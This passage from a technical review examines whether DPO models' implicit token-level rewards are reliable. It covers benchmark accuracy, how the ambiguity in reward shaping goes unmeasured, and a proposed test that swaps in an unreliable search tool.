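Newer results are also mixed. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a DPO model's implicit reward averaged 55.4 and a leading explicit reward model averaged 70.0, but the two were trained on different data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the loss of accuracy also depends on the variant of DPO.

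None of these accuracy figures measures the shaping ambiguity, because the tests compare complete responses to the same prompt, where shaping cancels. A model could rank every pair correctly and still assign the wrong reward to each token. The errors that Razin and colleagues found are a separate problem, caused by how the network generalizes to new wording.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that training on whole responses constrains the total reward but only weakly constrains how it is divided among tokens. The resulting scores could still rank familiar responses, but became unreliable at locating faulty steps when the format changed. In theory, DPO's token rewards would be unique if people had compared every possible response, because the probabilities of the next token must sum to 1, but real training covers a tiny fraction of responses. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the set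 of tokens in the top fifth by implicit reward changed considerably during training.

These studies measure how the division of reward among tokens behaves in practice, but not which division matches what people value. The predicted failure with a new tool is also untested here, since Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues changed the prompts and responses but not the dynamics. A direct test would be to train a model with a reliable search engine, replace the engine with an unreliable one, and check whether the old token rewards still favour searching when people no longer prefer the results.
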